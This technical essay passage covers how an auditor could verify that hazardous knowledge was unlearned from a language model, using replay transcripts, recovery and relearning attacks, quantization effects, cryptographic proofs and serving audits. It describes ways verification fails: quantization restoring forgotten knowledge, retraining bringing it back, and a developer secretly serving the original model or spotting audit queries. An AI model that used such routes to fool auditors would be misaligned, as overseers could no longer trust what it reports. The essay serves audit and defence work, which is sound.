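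A verifier can narrow this gap by planting the facts more deeply, with each one stated in many wordings and mixed into a large amount of ordinary text. The verifier can also run the recorded procedure on harmless facts that the model learned in its original training, such as details of ordinary biology that nobody could guess. These facts have no control model, but they entered the weights the same way as the hazardous knowledge. If the planted facts vanish after a few steps and the originally learned ones do not, the planted facts are a poor guide to how the procedure affects hazardous knowledge. If the harmless biology comes back after retraining on other harmless biology, the verifier has strong evidence against the procedure without having handled hazardous material in the test.

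## What a transcript would have to be combined with

Suppose the verifier in the running case has replayed all 300 steps, tested the final weights in every way described so far and recovered nothing. A regulator wants to know about the model that people will use. The verifier needs seven premises to draw a conclusion about that model from these results, and replay supplies only one of them.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | What can happen without it |
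|---|---|---|
| The run started from the model the developer claims to have treated | A fingerprint of that model, published before the run | The developer unlearns a decoy |
| The forget set covers the hazardous knowledge | Tests on facts that the forget texts leave out | The model keeps whatever the texts missed |
| The recorded steps produced the final weights | Replay | The developer ran something else |
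| Such steps remove what they target | A proof, or trials of the same procedure on known facts | The steps only suppress the knowledge |
| The final weights withstand recovery attempts up to a stated budget | Relearning and other attacks, with controls | A cheap attack brings the knowledge back |
| The model in use has the tested weights | A matching fingerprint, or trusted hardware | The product runs on other weights |
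| Nothing later puts the knowledge back | Checks on every update and every connected data source | A routine update restores it |

Small doubts about the premises add up. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the probability that all seven hold would be $0.9^7$, or about 48%. A perfect replay would make one premise certain, which would raise that only to 53%. If the verifier still thinks there is only a 20% chance that the procedure removes knowledge, this argument cannot support the conclusion with more than 20% confidence, however exact the replay.

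A proof about the unlearning procedure can partly replace recovery tests on the resulting model, and vice versa. The tests have to provide almost all the evidence that the knowledge is gone unless there is a good proof, in which case they mainly check that the proof's assumptions hold.

### The model and the data at the start

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that makes a second model, correctly deletes a customer's data from that one and keeps serving the first. The paper therefore requires proof that the unlearning ran correctly, which is the only part replay covers, and also that the model in service before the deletion had learned from the data and that the model in service afterwards is the result of the unlearning.

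In the running case, the developer could start the run from a model that never learned much about the hazardous subjects. Unlearning would then be easy, and both the replay and the tests would succeed. The developer can rule this out by publishing a hash of the original weights when it launches the model, before anyone asks for unlearning. The verifier then checks that the recorded starting weights match that hash and that the model with those weights can answer the hazardous questions.

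Even a certified procedure is meaningless if the forget texts were never in the training data, as may be true in the running case. The original model then already counts as one trained without them, so a procedure that changed nothing would match the retrained reference exactly. For the certificate to be evidence about hazardous knowledge, it has to cover the training documents the model learned that knowledge from, and nobody has a complete list of those.

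### Whether the procedure works

Cryptography does not help with this premise. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a company proves to its users that it has executed a deletion. One of the three unlearning methods implemented is a form of gradient ascent. The security theorem holds for any training and unlearning functions that the two sides have agreed on, even an unlearning function that returns the model unchanged. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore insist that both sides agree on a meaningful function, and compare this to choosing a secure cipher for an internet connection.

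Maheri and colleagues also write of their own zero-knowledge proofs that "[s]emantic forgetting is not a cryptographic guarantee." *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* measures how much information about the forgotten data the original and unlearned models still share, and finds a significant amount even when standard metrics look good, which is a reason to doubt the usual methods. A developer without a proof therefore has to show that the same procedure, with the same settings, removed facts from models whose knowledge the verifier controlled.

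### From the tested weights to the released weights

Developers often *quantize* a model before they release it, rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory. This can undo the unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a model that was unlearned with a variant of gradient ascent and tested on a benchmark about forgetting books. The model kept only 13% of the targeted knowledge before quantization, but had about 89% afterward.

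*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Quantization to $N$ bits divides the range of the weights into buckets of width

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

and gives every weight in a bucket the same value. Suppose the weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8. With four bits, each bucket is 0.1 wide. If unlearning moved a weight by 0.001, the weight has crossed into another bucket only about 1% of the time. In the other 99%, rounding gives exactly the value it would have given for the original model. With eight bits the buckets are 0.00625 wide, and the same change survives about 16% of the time. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes because they have to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can erase most of their work.

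Some unlearning methods still work after quantization. *KUDA* reports no consistent recovery after quantization to four or eight bits, including on the WMDP questions. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) presents a method whose four-bit models behave much like the full-precision ones on a benchmark of news articles. But a verifier can't tell from the full-precision weights which kind of method the developer used, so the verifier should test the quantized file itself. Quantization by simple rounding is a fixed calculation, so the developer can add it to the transcript as a last step, and the verifier can repeat it and publish a hash of the result.

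For released weights, that hash is nearly enough, because anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash and check whether it is the file the verifier tested.

### A model behind an interface

A customer who only sends prompts and receives answers has no file to check, and the answers are poor evidence of what produced them. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) fooled output-based checks on image classifiers about 97% of the time without changing the models' internal representations.

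A developer need not even be dishonest for the original model to stay in use. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a system that works like this:

1. The original model drafts an answer to the user's prompt.
2. The system compares how probable the original and the unlearned model find the words of the draft.
3. If the original finds them much more probable on average, the system discards the draft.
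4. The original model drafts again, with the content words of the rejected draft blocked.

The unlearned model serves only as a filter here, and the original model writes every answer. Tiwary and colleagues report that this improved performance on retained knowledge for nine of the eleven unlearning methods they tried. This setup may suppress the hazardous knowledge adequately for customers who only type prompts. But a developer could hand over a true transcript of the unlearned model, and that model could pass every test, while the product runs on weights that still hold the knowledge.

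Researchers have tried to detect from outside which model a service uses. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers a service that sends a fraction of requests to a substitute. If the developer in the running case used the original model for 1% of requests, an auditor who sent 100 prompts would have a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of never reaching it. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that an honest service may run the model with different settings from the auditor's, which the auditor can mistake for a substitution.

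These audits look for cheaper models that a company substitutes to save money. A developer trying to deceive an auditor about unlearning would instead substitute the original model, which probably answers questions on ordinary subjects much as the unlearned one does. The auditor would therefore have to ask about the hazardous subjects, and the developer could watch for such questions.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method reliably exposes a provider determined to cheat. The strongest option it finds is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program and weights it has loaded. The customer compares that statement with the published hashes. Weng and colleagues add a second protected program that keeps sending test requests to the first and raises an alarm if the wrong model answers. The customer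 then has to trust the hardware maker, which for most is probably easier than trusting a company to report on itself.

### Later updates

Companies keep training their models. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that a company could prove a deletion in one round and put the same record back in the next, so a single proof of unlearning is not enough. Their system links the proofs for all rounds into a chain.

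After round $i$, the company publishes hashes of the model, of the set $D_i$ of records it counts as training data, and of the set $U_i$ of all records it has deleted so far. If it trained the model in that round, it proves that it used the agreed training function. If it deleted something, it proves that it used the agreed unlearning function. In both cases it also proves that

$$D_i \cap U_i = \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad U_{i-1} \subseteq U_i.$$

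No deleted record is in the training data, and the list of deleted records never loses an entry. So a record deleted in round 3 is still on the list in round 10 and cannot be in the training data then. To convince a particular user, the company only has to show that her record is on the list. Somebody must check the proofs in every round. This can be an auditor or a majority of honest users, who see only hashes and proofs.

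The proofs are slow. Proving the training took about four and a half minutes for a linear model with ten inputs and 100 training records, and 24 minutes for a neural network with four hidden units. The method is far too slow for a seven-billion-weight model, but a verifier who replays each update could keep the same two lists without any cryptography.

The chain protects against the return of a deleted record, but the same knowledge can return in a different record. In an earlier version of the paper, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a company could add the deleted data again under another user's name. A public log of all added data might reveal this, but no one could tell from the log whether the company had cheated or another user happened to have the same data. Hazardous knowledge is even harder to keep out, because a paraphrase of a deleted paper has a different hash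 and may contain all the same facts. The developer would have to filter the content of every later training set, much as O'Brien and colleagues did before training.

If the unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, a routine update could restore it by accident, as happened when Doshi and Stickland trained on ordinary web pages. Every proof in the chain would still be valid, so the verifier has to repeat the tests after each update, even if the new data look harmless.

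A product also keeps information outside the model's weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists document stores that the model can search, caches of earlier answers, and the memories that AI agents keep or share. Any of these can hold or reintroduce what the developer removed from the model.

Anyone can train released weights further, so nobody can promise that later changes won't restore the knowledge. A developer can only offer evidence about how much training it would take to restore it.

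### Who keeps the transcript

A verifier needs the original weights and the forget set to replay the run, so the transcript has to preserve the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove. Anyone who stole the transcript could get that knowledge from it without having to recover it from the unlearned model.

The transcript can be more useful to an attacker than the original model alone. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) studies an attacker who has copies of a model from before and after a deletion. The attacker compares the two models' predictions to find out what the company removed, and extracts significantly more of the deleted data than by attacking the earlier model alone. This works even when the company has retrained without the data, so perfect unlearning does not protect against someone who has both models.

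Random seeds need separate treatment. Eisenhofer and colleagues make the seed public so that users can verify the whole computation. Publishing the seed would be a serious mistake for a certified method whose guarantee relies on secret noise, especially if the developer also released the final weights.

The developer and the verifier have three main ways to limit these risks. They can encrypt the transcript and split the key so that neither can open it alone. This keeps a later audit possible, but the risks remain for as long as the transcript is stored. They can restrict the verifier to working on the developer's premises, which avoids creating a second copy but makes every future audit depend on the developer's goodwill. Or they can destroy the transcript after the audit.

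The developer could destroy the original model, but nobody can prove that no copy remains. The guarantees in Weng et al. and Maheri et al. don't cover surviving copies. Deleting only the starting weights would be pointless, because the checkpoint after the first step is almost identical to them. If the developer keeps the batches and settings, someone might also be able to run simple gradient steps backwards from the final weights and get close to the original.

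There are good reasons to want a second audit, since recovery attacks improve and mathematicians find errors in proofs. Trying a new attack requires only the final weights, but measuring how much of the original knowledge it recovers, or repeating the procedure on planted facts, requires the original model. A sensible compromise would be to keep the code, settings, hashes and test results permanently, and to keep the original weights and the forget set, under seal, only while the product is in use. The verifier should destroy the noise seed as soon as the replay is finished. Later auditors then can't replay the noisy steps and have to trust the verifier's result.

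All of this assumes that the original model is secret. Zephyr-7B is public, so an attacker who wants its knowledge of biology can download the original and ignore the unlearned version.

### Three certificates

What the verifier in the running case can honestly sign depends on which of this evidence exists. With replay alone, the certificate could read:

> We re-executed all 300 recorded steps, starting from the weights with hash A. Every checkpoint matched within the stated tolerance, and the run produced the weights with hash B. We did not assess what knowledge either model contains.

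If the developer releases the weights, the transcript lets people confirm that their copy came from the recorded run, but it gives them no reason to treat the model as safer than the original. The transcript is even less useful if customers can only reach the model through an interface, because they cannot tell whether the model they are using has the weights from that run.

After recovery tests, the verifier could sign something stronger:

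> We re-executed the run and obtained the weights with hash B. We tried to recover hazardous facts from these weights by prompting, retraining on related facts and on unrelated text, and quantizing. We ran each attack up to the budget listed below. No attack raised accuracy on the held-out facts by more than the listed margin over our controls. The same attacks exposed the knowledge in most of the models where we had deliberately hidden it. A larger budget or a new attack might succeed.

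The developer in the running case would probably not get this certificate, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy from a very similar model. A developer who did get it could tell a regulator roughly how much effort recovery would take. If the weights are released, that estimate goes out of date as attacks improve, so the certificate should carry a date. The certificate is much more useful if customers can reach the model only through an interface, because they have far fewer attacks available. But the developer must then also prove that it is running the tested weights, and the verifier must repeat the tests after every update.

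For a certified procedure, the wording changes again:

> We supplied the random seed after the developer had committed to the weights, data and settings. We re-executed every step and obtained the weights with hash B. A published proof shows that this procedure's output is within ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ of the output of a procedure that never used the documents on the attached list. The guarantee does not cover facts stated in other documents, and it does not hold against anyone who has the original weights or the seed.

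This would be the most valuable of the three for released weights, because no amount of later training can undo the guarantee. But the noisy fine-tuning described earlier adds far too much noise for a model with seven billion weights, so the developer could not earn the certificate that way. Retraining on filtered data would support a similar statement without the noise, but would be much more expensive. If customers can only use the model through an interface, the certificate protects against attacks they cannot carry out, but not against the most likely failures. The company could still serve the original model, or connect the product to a search tool that finds the deleted documents.

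### Whether replay is worth the trouble

The verifier should run the recovery tests before the replay, because they need only the final weights. If the tests bring the hazardous knowledge back, the regulator can skip the replay, and nobody has to hand over the original weights or the forget set.

Replay becomes useful when the tests find nothing, because it makes it very hard for the developer to have used a method other than the one it reported. It also ties the test results to one file and one procedure, so the developer cannot prepare a special model for the audit and claim that its usual method produced it.

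The verifier also gets a procedure that other people can repeat on planted facts and different forget sets to find out where it fails. If someone later discovers an attack that defeats it, a regulator who has kept the settings and hashes can look up which other models went through the same procedure and have them retested.
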